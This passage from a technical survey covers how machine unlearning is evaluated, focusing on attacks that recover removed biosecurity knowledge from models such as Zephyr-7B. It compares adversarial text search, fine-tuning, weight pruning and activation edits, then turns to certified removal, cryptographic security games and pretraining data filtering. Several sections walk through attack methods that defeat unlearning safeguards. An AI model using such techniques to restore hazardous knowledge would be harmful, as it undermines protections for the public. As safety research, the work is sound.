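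The image researchers also found ways to spot a weak attack. An attacker with more freedom can do everything a weaker one can, so a defence that seems to hold up better against the stronger attacker has not been tested properly. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy against attackers who could change every pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole picture grey, which leaves a classifier nothing to label. For unlearning, the equivalent check is to let an attacker fine-tune on the entire forget set without limit. If the score doesn't return to its original level, the attack is probably badly set up, unless the model is too damaged to learn.

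### Re-testing the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked unlearning methods much as Athalye and colleagues had attacked image defences. They used Zephyr-7B and the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP, and compared RMU and NPO with DPO, a standard form of safety training that teaches a model to refuse. Their attacker has the weights of both the unlearned model and the original, and can alter the unlearned model's internal states while it runs. They count unlearning as failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy without supplying the knowledge from outside.

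Before any of this training the model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, and chance is 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent afterwards.

| What the attacker did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the question normally | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Read answers off the internal states | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Put a searched-for text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleted a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
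| Removed one component of each layer's internal state | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The three methods score within two points of each other on ordinary questions, but those scores don't predict how they perform under attack. Attacks recover all the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. NPO resists attacks best, but its scores under attack are still far above chance. Its MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, also fell from 58.1 to 52.1, while RMU's fell only to 57.1. After fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models returned to their original level.

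RMU would have passed a weaker evaluation. Reading the internal states recovers almost nothing, and earlier researchers had reported that the standard automatic search for adversarial text also failed. RMU disturbs the internal states whenever the model processes hazardous material, and Łucki and colleagues warn that this noise can make the standard search fail even when the knowledge is still present. This is very similar to the spoiled gradients in the image defences. After they redesigned the search to account for RMU's mechanism, accuracy rose 24 points to 53.9%. They tuned the added text on six of the benchmark's own questions, but those make up only half a point of the score.

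The experiment is harsher than the image re-tests because Athalye and colleagues broke defences under the conditions that the designers had claimed, whereas RMU's designers claimed protection only against people who send prompts. Most rows of the table show that the knowledge remained in the weights, which doesn't contradict that claim. The row with the added text comes nearest to contradicting it, since the attacker needs the weights to find the text but only a prompt to use it. An attacker who already had the original model would have no reason to attack the unlearned copy, but Łucki and colleagues built a version of the internal-state attack that doesn't need the original, and fine-tuning doesn't need it either.

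Multiple-choice accuracy may also overstate what an attacker gains. With the most effective added texts, the RMU model could pick the right letter but not hold a conversation, and when it did hold one, its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Multiple-choice accuracy is therefore good evidence of what the weights contain, but weaker evidence of how useful the model would be to someone planning harm.

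Evaluators have been slow to adopt this lesson. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found that most published evaluations still assume an attacker who can only send queries. They conclude that TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE measure whether a model suppresses an answer but can't certify removal under attack. They also conclude that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model equivalent to the control.

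### Training against relearning

The min-max objective also carries over, with one change. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), Fan, Jia and colleagues let the imagined attacker alter the weights instead of the input:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λ × R(θ) ]

F is the forget loss, which is low when the model fails on the forget set, R is the loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker's δ is now a change to the weights of total size at most ρ. To a first approximation the worst change is a single step of length ρ straight up the slope of F, which turns the forget term into

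F(θ) + ρ × (steepness of F at θ)

The developer therefore looks for weights where the model forgets well and the surrounding loss surface is flat, so that a small change to the weights in any direction doesn't bring the knowledge back. Optimisation researchers already had a method of this form, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which they used to help models generalise.

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO, again on Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned the models on a few forget-set examples. The table shows their results converted to accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where lower accuracy means better forgetting.

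| Fine-tuning by the attacker | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, two passes | 60% | 37% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

The gain is large against an attacker who fine-tunes on 20 examples, and MMLU accuracy is only two points lower than with NPO alone, 42% compared with 44%. Łucki and colleagues measured 58% for the original model, so most of the drop came from NPO. An attacker with 60 examples recovers about three quarters of the above-chance accuracy. These scores are also averages over five random draws of fine-tuning data, and a real attacker could keep the best of the five.

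The bound is one likely reason that the protection wears off, because it keeps the weight changes simulated in training much smaller than those an attacker makes in the test. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, because 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, a change with an L2 norm of 0.01 moves each weight by about a ten-millionth. A single early step of the Adam optimiser, at a common learning rate of 0.00001, can move each weight about 80 times as far.

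The single step may also matter. When Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers against a one-step attack with a large bound, the networks learned to resist that attack but not attacks with many steps. One-step training worked reasonably well with small bounds. Fan and colleagues' results don't distinguish this explanation from one based on the size of ρ.

NPO with SAM also lost none of its unlearning effect under the adversarial text search, while plain NPO lost a good deal. But Łucki and colleagues designed that search for earlier unlearning methods, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against evaluating a new defence only with attacks that broke previous ones. The resistance to text attacks should count as provisional until someone builds an attack specifically for flattened models.

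### Where the analogy breaks

Several researchers who spent years breaking image defences think adversarial machine learning has become harder with language models. In the ICML position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list seven difficulties in defining, solving and evaluating adversarial problems. They find all of these in unlearning except the difficulty of reproducing results.

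Definitions of adversarial examples for images limit how much an attacker may change the input. Without a limit, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. In unlearning, researchers usually let the attacker enter any prompt, because a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the question. But some successful attacks don't show that the model retained the fact, as when the prompt itself supplies it, and researchers have not agreed on a rule that excludes only those cases.

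Attackers can also change the model. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can simply make it inaccurate. But a person who wants a forgotten fact doesn't mind if fine-tuning ruins the model's other abilities. The evaluator therefore has to search over weights as well as inputs, and Rando and colleagues estimate that the weight space often has 1,000 times as many dimensions.

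Success is also harder to score. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but free text needs a judge, usually another language model. These judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A developer whose filter resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing the same successful attacks that the judge misses.

It is also hard to define what the model should forget. Someone who removes one labelled picture from a training set knows exactly what is missing, but a concept such as Stephen King has no clear boundary and overlaps with knowledge that the model should keep.

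The min-max objective is also harder to apply to text than to images. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a program can follow the gradient to a good attack, but text comes in separate tokens, which makes the gradient a less reliable guide. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models by hand than programs do, so developers can't reliably compute the inner maximum they would want to train against.

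Some of these points matter more than others. The missing bound is partly a choice, because an evaluator can limit an attacker's draws, paraphrases or fine-tuning steps. The scoring problem nearly disappears for facts with short, exact answers. Changes to the weights are a concern only when the attacker has the weights, so a company that keeps its model on its own servers faces something closer to the image problem, and it can also respond to attacks as they appear. The unclear edge of a concept is the hardest problem to get around, because choosing an attacker does not settle what the model was supposed to forget.

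### Objections and replies

Rando and colleagues discuss several reasons why others are less pessimistic. One is that the field has finally turned to the real problem. Nobody expected real attackers to limit themselves to changes of 8 brightness levels, so an apparent lack of progress against unbounded attackers may only mean that security is hard. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a deployed system is useful even when nobody can define the harm precisely. But for work that aims at scientific understanding, they want problems with exact rules, so that researchers can tell whether one method is better than another.

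Another objection is that the language problem may be simpler. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, so the right output depends on the input. A language model that should never give instructions for building explosives has an easier rule, because the context doesn't matter. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions.

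The objection is even weaker for unlearning. A model that has to forget where an author was born must still name the city when someone asks for directions or for the capital of a country. It has to lose the connection between the author and the city, and whether a sentence reveals that connection depends on the conversation. A rule against ever outputting a particular string works for an exact phone number or a long copied passage, but not for most facts.

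A third argument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that failures in typical use have become rarer, but say that the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful text under attack. As in the disagreement between A and B, both sides can be right because they use different measures.

The case for bounded toy problems depends on the purpose of the pixel bound. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it to create an exercise that was easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. A small enough change doesn't alter what an image shows, so the evaluator can reuse the original label instead of having people check millions of new images.

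Clear rules let dozens of groups compare results, but the defences they developed didn't generalise. Nobody had broken the best defence for handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues, within the pixel bound. Its accuracy still fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of the images, leaving the digits easy to read. Drawing random lines across an image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would need changes too small to see and could not find one, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over.

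Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers should study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues, looking at the same history, want more well-defined problems. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Gilmer and colleagues object to presenting the pixel bound as security but accept that there may be other reasons to study it.

### A bounded problem for forgetting

The pixel bound kept the right answer known. A good bound for unlearning would serve the same purpose, though it need not take the same form. It would let the evaluator know that a recovered fact came from the model and not from the attacker. Limiting the number of words an attacker may change doesn't ensure this, since one added word can give away a fact. Limiting how far the weights may move doesn't ensure it either.

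A developer could arrange this by training a small model from scratch on text that includes invented people, each with a random ten-digit number, and then unlearning some of the numbers. The attackers get everything except the numbers they are trying to recover. A guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so a correct number must have come from the weights, and comparing digits replaces the judge. Fine-tuning on some people's numbers can't teach the model the others, as in Deeb and Roger's test with birthdays. Planting the numbers during the original training matters because, in their experiments, facts learned through later fine-tuning were easier to remove.

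The attacker then needs a limit that makes results comparable. Rando and colleagues mention added text of a fixed length as one possible bound. For very short texts, an evaluator could find the true maximum. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 possible one-token additions, and a program can try them all for each question. With two tokens, the number of additions rises to about a billion, too many to try for every fact, so from there on the result again depends on how well someone searches. The exact one-token score would still be useful, because researchers could check their search methods against it before trusting them on longer texts. For attackers who hold the weights, the limit could be a number of fine-tuning examples, with the score taken from the best settings that anyone finds.

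The history of the pixel bound suggests the next problem would be that developers train directly against one-token additions and score very well, much as RULE did on the TOFU questions it had trained on. A second set of attacks that break the bound, and that developers don't see in advance, would show whether the gains extend any further. Even then, random numbers have a clear boundary that real subjects lack. A method that reliably removed them would solve the problem for unguessable facts such as phone numbers, but removing a subject like virology would still need a different test.

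## The analogy with cryptographic security games

Nobody can list every attack on an encrypted message or an unlearned model. Cryptographers get around this with a security game, which has fixed rules, and call a system secure if no efficient player can win noticeably more often than by guessing. Several researchers have defined forgetting in the same way.

### A coin toss and a guess

In the game for encryption, one player, the challenger, holds a secret key. The other, the adversary, writes two messages of equal length and sends both to the challenger, who tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and sends back the result. The adversary has to say which message it was. Guessing blindly wins half the time, and the adversary's advantage measures any improvement on that:

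advantage = | P(answers "first" | first was encrypted) − P(answers "first" | second was encrypted) |

An adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, an adversary with advantage v is right with probability ½ + v/2.

Encryption is secure in this sense if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter λ, usually the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial in λ, it is smaller than one divided by that polynomial once λ is large enough. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, and at λ = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

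This is a worst-case standard because the adversary picks the messages. If the encryption revealed only whether a message mentions Paris, the adversary would submit one message that does and one that doesn't. The adversary also knows exactly how the system works, apart from the key.

In a stronger version of the game, the adversary can also ask the challenger to encrypt messages of its choice. A scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way then fails, because the adversary can ask for the encryption of the first message and compare it with the ciphertext it was given. Secure encryption therefore has to be randomized, and a similar argument applies to unlearning.

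### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require an unlearned model to be hard to tell from a control, but they put no limit on the adversary's computing power. Let U(D, x) be the model that results from training on a data set D and then unlearning the record x. The method performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

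P(U(D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(control ∈ T) + δ

P(control ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(D, x) ∈ T) + δ

The control is trained on D without x, and the probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. No outcome may be much more likely with one model than with the other. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows small violations of that limit.

Any yes-or-no test on the weights defines a set T of models that pass it. Suppose a model passes if some wording makes it give the birth city at least nine times in ten. Almost no control passes, so the first inequality limits the method's probability of producing a passing model to about δ. With δ = 0.0001, the method can produce a model like A at most about once in 10,000 runs.

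The same inequality limits every attack, including fine-tuning, because an attack is a computation that starts from the weights. If an attack extracts the city from controls with probability 0.002, then at ε = 1 it extracts the city from unlearned models with probability at most 0.0055. A method that typically produced models like B, which leak it with probability 0.02, would need an ε of at least 2.3.

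The requirement also covers every data set and every record, so it must hold for the record the model memorises most strongly. But it applies to the method rather than to any single model, so one unlucky run could still produce A.

The definition comes from differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one record barely changes the distribution of trained models. A model trained that way needs no unlearning because it already resembles the control. Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy, and they want a removal method that loses less accuracy than differential privacy and takes less computation than retraining.

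Guo and colleagues' method works on linear classifiers. It takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move the weights close to where training without the record would have left them. The small remaining difference can still reveal the record. Suppose a linear model has a separate weight for each record, and that weight is zero unless the record was in the training data. If removal leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who sees it knows the record was there. The method therefore adds a random term to the training loss, large enough to hide what the Newton step leaves behind.

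On a scene-classification task, this lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In return, the model could process more than 10,000 removals before it had to be retrained, and each removal took less than 1/250 as long as retraining. The guarantee covered only the final linear layer. The network beneath it was trained on public data, and none of the removal requests applied to it.

These results used ε = 1, which is looser than it may sound. Under an (ε, δ) certificate, the best possible adversary can tell an unlearned model from a control with probability up to

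(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. A cryptographer would reject all three.

Lowering ε requires more noise, and covering every possible data set requires still more. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) reports a case in which noise set for the worst possible data set left the model's predictions nearly random. The paper's method instead sets the noise according to the data the model keeps. For a Newton step, if the loss on that data has twice the curvature assumed in the worst case, the method needs an eighth of the noise.

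### Telling forgotten examples from unseen ones

Few unlearning methods come with a certificate, so Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, use a game to measure those that don't. They randomly split a data set into a retain set and equally sized forget and test sets. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary gets the unlearned model and a supply of examples, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to say which set they came from.

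For an adversary a and an unlearning method U,

Adv(a, U) = (1/|S|) × | Σ P(a answers "test" | forget examples) − Σ P(a answers "test" | test examples) |

Both sums run over all possible splits, and |S| is the number of splits. The quality of the unlearning is 1 minus the largest advantage of any efficient adversary.

Summing over all splits calibrates the measure, so the advantage for retraining is always exactly zero. An ordinary membership inference attack doesn't guarantee this, because it can favour some examples for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose that, on one split, an attack answers "test" for 70% of the forget examples and 40% of the test examples, a difference of 0.3. Another split has the same retain set but swaps the other two sets. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so the attack behaves the same way on both splits, and the second difference is −0.3, which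 cancels the first.

Nobody can train a model for every split, so the practical version, which Tu and colleagues call the SWAP test, uses one random split and its swapped partner. For each of several existing membership attacks, it averages the two signed differences and takes the absolute value, then it reports the largest result. Retraining still has an advantage of zero in theory under this test, but it could have an advantage of 1 if the test used two random splits that weren't swaps of each other.

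Tu and colleagues ran the test on image classifiers that had to forget a tenth of their training data. Retraining scored 0.993 out of 1, and the best approximate method scored 0.888. A model with no unlearning still scored 0.587, which means the best attack had an advantage of only 0.413 against it. They attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks. The practical score is an upper limit on the quality of unlearning, and better attacks would lower the score.

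The practical adversary also sees only one randomly drawn example, so the score is an average over data points and can hide rare failures. A method that exposes one person in 1,000 would still have a quality of about 0.999. In the full game, the adversary can draw many examples, and 3,000 draws would give it a 95% chance of seeing the exposed person's record. The game also allows sensitive records to be drawn more often, but in the experiments all records were equally likely.

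Tu and colleagues prove that under certified removal the advantage is at most 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)), and they present their experiments as confirming this. However, once ε exceeds about 1.1, this bound is above 1, the largest possible advantage. The experiments used differentially private models with ε of 50, 150 and 600, so no result could have contradicted the bound. Quality fell as ε rose, which is consistent with the theorem.

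### Telling the unlearned model from the control

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) follow the encryption game more closely in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*. They define computational unlearning with a seven-step game.

1. The challenger tells the adversary how the training and unlearning algorithms work.
2. The adversary chooses the training data.
3. The challenger trains a model on it and sends that model to the adversary.
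4. The adversary chooses the forget set.
5. The challenger unlearns the forget set from the model, and separately trains a control on the remaining data.
6. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order and sends both models.
7. The adversary says which is which.

In one version of the game, the adversary gets the weights of the two final models, and in the other it can only query them. The unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary wins with probability more than negligibly above one half. Retraining from scratch passes, so Brimhall and colleagues also want unlearning to take less computation than retraining.

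They tested four methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One adversary measured how far each model's outputs on the forget set were from the original model's. Unlearned models were usually much closer to the original than controls were. Another adversary used a membership inference score. Many unlearning methods are designed to minimize this score, and they often pushed it below the control's, which let the adversary distinguish the unlearned models from the controls.

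Over 128 trials per setting, the adversaries won more than 60% of the time for every forget set size, an advantage above 0.2. When the forget set was an entire class, such as all the pictures of one kind of animal, they won every time. This is strong evidence against the claim that the methods imitate retraining, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could learn about any forgotten picture.

### The theorem on deterministic unlearning

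Brimhall and colleagues also prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass their game if training is random. The adversary has the original model and knows the algorithm, so it can rerun the unlearning, obtain exactly the same model as the challenger, and look for the match. The same attack breaks deterministic encryption.

The published proof has gaps, though the theorem survives. Let p_max be the probability of the single most likely model that training on the remaining data can produce. The adversary is certain to win unless the control happens to be identical to the unlearned model. That happens with probability at most p_max, and even then a coin toss wins half the time. So the adversary wins with probability at least

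1 − p_max/2

The paper ignores the coin toss and uses 1 − p_max as the adversary's chance of winning. Its proof assumes that training has a min-entropy above one bit, so p_max is below one half. Under the paper's formula, this guarantees only that the adversary wins more than half the time, while the corrected formula guarantees at least 75%.

The paper, however, defines random training using Shannon entropy, which averages over all possible models rather than depending only on the most likely one. Suppose training gives the same model 99% of the time and otherwise gives one of 2¹⁰⁰ others with equal probability. The Shannon entropy is 1.08 bits, enough to meet the definition, but the guaranteed win rate is only 50.5%.

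An efficient training program can only produce a model of limited length, say L bits, where L is at most polynomial in λ. If the Shannon entropy is at least one bit, the models other than the most likely one must have a total probability of roughly 1/L or more. The adversary's advantage is then at least about 1/L, which is not negligible. In practice, two independent training runs of a neural network almost never produce identical weights, so the adversary nearly always wins.

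The theorem detects whether an unlearning procedure is repeatable, which has little to do with whether the model remembers the forget set. Suppose a developer unlearns by retraining from scratch on the remaining data, always with the same published random seed. The resulting model fails the game even though it has never seen the forget set, because the adversary can run the same procedure, get the same weights, and tell the model from a control trained with a fresh seed.

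### Does certified unlearning use randomness?

Brimhall and colleagues conclude from their theorem that certified removal can never pass, because it uses randomness during training but not during unlearning. This is right for Guo and colleagues' method, whose Newton step is deterministic. *Hard to Forget* (2021) also describes that method's noise as part of the learning algorithm.

It is wrong for certified deep unlearning, one of the four methods Brimhall and colleagues tested. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimate the retrained weights with a modified Newton step, and as a final step add fresh Gaussian noise to every weight. Brimhall and colleagues varied the size of this noise in their experiment. Other certified methods also add noise at this stage, including one by Sekhari and colleagues that *Gaussian Certified Unlearning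 in High Dimensions* (2025) describes and those in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026). The theorem therefore doesn't rule these methods out.

Even so, the adversary identified certified deep unlearning in every trial, at all five noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1. One likely reason is that the noise was far too small for a meaningful certificate. Zhang and colleagues require a standard deviation of at least

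σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the estimated weights and the retrained ones. For a network they trained on CIFAR-10, the smallest Δ they report is 43.8. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, σ would be about 190 for every weight, which would ruin the network. Brimhall and colleagues used a different network, but if its Δ was similar, even their largest noise corresponds to an ε in the thousands. A certificate that loose allows the adversary to win every time.

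Unlearning also seems to have changed little by Zhang and colleagues' own scores. On the CIFAR-10 forget set, the original model scored 88.0, the unlearned one 87.8 and the retrained one 82.7, though the first two scores varied by three to four points between runs. Zhang and colleagues also had to choose two constants in the limit by hand, because finding the true values for a real network can be intractable, and they acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

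The two teams also use different controls. Zhang and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a retrained model put through the same noisy procedure. Brimhall and colleagues compare it with a plain retrained model, so an adversary might win just by detecting the noise. They suggest that a certificate with a tight enough bound could be a workable alternative when the adversary doesn't have the original model.

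### Why differential privacy makes the model useless

Differential privacy offers another way to pass the game. If a model's answers are random enough that no single record noticeably affects them, the developer can return the original model as the unlearned one. Brimhall and colleagues show that when the adversary can only send queries, this works only if ε and δ are both negligible, because otherwise the adversary could add up small differences over many queries.

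The adversary chooses the forget set and may choose all the data, in which case the control is an untrained model. If doing nothing still passes, the original model must be indistinguishable from an untrained one and therefore useless. The same follows from removing the records one at a time. If each removal makes a negligible difference, so do 50,000 removals together, and the final model has learned nothing. With ε = 1, which is common in practice, the differences can add up, so a differentially private model can still learn.

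This result is narrower than the phrase "utility collapse" suggests. It applies to a method that returns the original model, and Brimhall and colleagues limit it to noise added when the model answers, not during training. It doesn't show that changing the model must destroy its utility.

### A game about the fact itself

In the games so far, the adversary can win without learning anything about the content of the forgotten data. Deeb and Roger's definition, which requires zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, suggests a game that avoids this. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether the fictitious author was born in Oslo or Lisbon, trains a model on text that gives that city, and unlearns the fact. The adversary receives the model, knows both candidate cities and the whole procedure, and has to say which city the coin chose. The advantage is

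| P(answers "Oslo" | Oslo) − P(answers "Oslo" | Lisbon) |

The control, C, was never trained on the text, so it passes this test even if it makes some lucky guesses, just as it passed Deeb and Roger's. Putting the answer in the prompt doesn't help the adversary, who doesn't know which answer to put there.

If the adversary has the weights and unlimited computing power, zero advantage and zero mutual information are the same condition. Both mean that the weights have the same distribution whichever city the coin chose. When the best possible advantage is v, the mutual information in bits lies between

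1 − h((1 + v)/2) and v

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An advantage of 0.1, or a 55% win rate, corresponds to between 0.007 and 0.1 bits.

The two conditions differ when the adversary has to be efficient. A model's weights could contain the city encrypted with a public key whose matching private key the developer destroyed. The weights would still determine the city, so the mutual information would be a full bit, but no efficient adversary could read it. This model would meet a cryptographer's standard but not Deeb and Roger's definition.

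Model A can also reveal the secret because the true city appears too rarely in its answers. Suppose the adversary doesn't know A's bad wording and asks in an ordinary one. The true city appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers. Assume that each of the 499 other candidates appears at the control's normal rate of 2 in 1,000. Over 10,000 answers, the true city appears about 10 times and the other city about 20 times. The adversary picks the city that appears less often and is right about 97% of the time. The same shortfall distinguishes A from C in Brimhall and colleagues' game, since the true city appears about 20 times in C's answers.

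So even if the developer fixed the bad wording, A would still reveal the city. A leaks less than the control on the 999 ordinary wordings, which counts in its favor under the average-case standard but against it in a security game. Brimhall and colleagues found membership scores below the control's, which is another example.

An evaluator can test many coin tosses with a single model. A developer could invent 1,000 people, toss a separate coin for each person's birth city, and train and unlearn one model on all of them. If an adversary then guessed 620 of the 1,000 cities correctly, the estimated advantage would be 0.24, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.30 if the guesses are independent. They may not be, because all the facts share one set of weights.

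### Where the analogy stops

Cryptographers establish security through reductions rather than failed attacks. A reduction is a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. The assumption that the problem is hard may be false, but it is explicit, and researchers can study it directly. No one has found a comparable problem for unlearning. For example, no one has proved that recovering a birth city from a model treated with NPO is at least as hard as factoring large numbers.

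*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) does give a reduction, but for a different claim. Its protocol is meant to let a company prove to a user that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the user's record is no longer in the training data. The protocol relies on hash functions for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output, and on short proofs that a computation was done correctly. These can establish that the procedure ran, but not what the weights still contain, so the proof is valid even if the procedure leaves the fact recoverable.

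Certified removal doesn't need a hardness assumption, because its guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. But it requires adding noise, and the loss function must meet conditions that researchers can check for linear models but not for large networks.

In encryption, the parameter λ sets the key length, and a slightly longer key makes an attack enormously harder while barely affecting the user. Brimhall and colleagues' definition also includes a λ, but nothing in a real model corresponds to key length. For a single trained model, the advantage is a fixed number, and someone has to decide whether 0.05, for example, is small enough. Brimhall and colleagues mention a fixed, non-negligible limit as a possible relaxation.

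Distinguishing is also easier than extracting. This makes the definition strong in encryption, because an adversary who can't tell two messages apart can't read either. But an adversary who can tell them apart may still be unable to extract the secret. Choosing between two cities takes about 10,000 ordinary answers from A, while picking out the true city from 500 candidates by looking for the one that comes up least takes about 40,000. Choosing among ten billion possible phone numbers in the same way would be hopeless. A developer who wants to hide *that* a person asked for deletion should therefore care about every distinguishing sign, while one who only wants to keep the phone number secret can tolerate many of them.

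The games also need a clearly bounded forget set, which Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge is harder to specify for language than for images. The two-version game avoids this problem by planting the fact to be forgotten. This works for a birth city, because the challenger can replace Oslo with Lisbon and leave the rest of the training data unchanged, but not for a broad subject like virology, which has no second version to train on.

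## The argument that a worst-case standard cannot be met

One objection to the worst-case standard is that no useful model could ever meet it. The argument has four steps.

1. A useful model has to keep knowledge related to whatever it forgets.
2. A capable attacker can rebuild the forgotten information from that knowledge, from the answers to harmless questions, or by giving the model a little new data.
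3. So for every useful model, some attacker succeeds.
4. A standard that every useful model fails is empty.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but it matters more for some facts than for others. Suppose the retain set includes an interview in which the fictitious author describes growing up in Portugal. The interview narrows the 500 candidate cities to perhaps 20, so even the control names the right one in about 1 of 20 answers. No model that uses the interview can keep its leak probability down to 0.02. The author's phone number is much safer, since the interview reveals little more than the country code. With a subject like virology, someone who understands the harmless parts can work out a good deal of the rest.

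The second premise groups together attacks that have little in common. An attacker who reasons from knowledge the model kept would do equally well against the control, as in the example of the tiger and the big striped cat. So would an attacker who breaks a forbidden question into harmless parts. If each part is textbook material, any model trained on the textbooks will answer it. But the attacker also has to know which parts to ask about and how they fit together, and that may be most of what the developer wanted to hide.

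New data is harder to judge, because the information could come from the attacker or from the weights. Models that never had the knowledge help separate the two. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about hazardous biology and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% in a final phase. They saw no loss of general ability. These models come close to the control that WMDP lacks, though a blocklist misses some relevant text and removes some harmless text.

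They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text from WMDP's forget set. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

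An attacker could get around filtering immediately by putting the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract came with the question. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal states on harmful text, prevented this. But no defense they tested, alone or in combination, resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

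So the second premise holds when the new data contains the answer, but then the attacker already had the answer. When the data only covers the same subject, a small amount restores much of the knowledge in an unlearned model but teaches much less to a model that never had it. Deeb and Roger's results in a test with birthdays were consistent with this.

The filtered models' resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also weak, scoring about 50% on WMDP's biology questions even without filtering. A better attack might have recovered more.

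Whether the third premise is true depends on what counts as a successful attack. Every useful model fails if the attacker may put the fact in the prompt or guess without limit. With a limit on guesses, the premise is false for some facts. An attacker using a model that never saw a particular random ten-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in 10,000 guesses. Cryptographers limit the attacker's time for the same reason.

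The final step therefore applies only to a standard that neither limits the attacker nor compares the model with a control. Even such a standard could rank models by how much effort the easiest successful attack takes.

### No easier than attacking the control

The obvious fix is to use the earlier rule that no attack in a stated class may do better against the unlearned model than against the control by more than τ. The Portuguese interview, the textbook questions and the passage in the prompt help the attacker equally against both, so none of them breaks the rule.

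The control is retrained from scratch without the forget set, so it meets this requirement by definition, apart from the randomness of training. The argument that no useful model can pass is therefore wrong. But nobody can retrain a large language model for every deletion request, so the remaining question is whether a method that needs much less compute can get the same result.

Meeting the worst-case standard does not make a model safe. The filtered models would come close to meeting it by construction, but they still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contains the relevant passage.

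### Training order

One negative answer starts from the order in which a model learned its data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call an unlearned model retrain-equivalent if

average over test inputs of ‖unlearned prediction − control's prediction‖² ≤ ε
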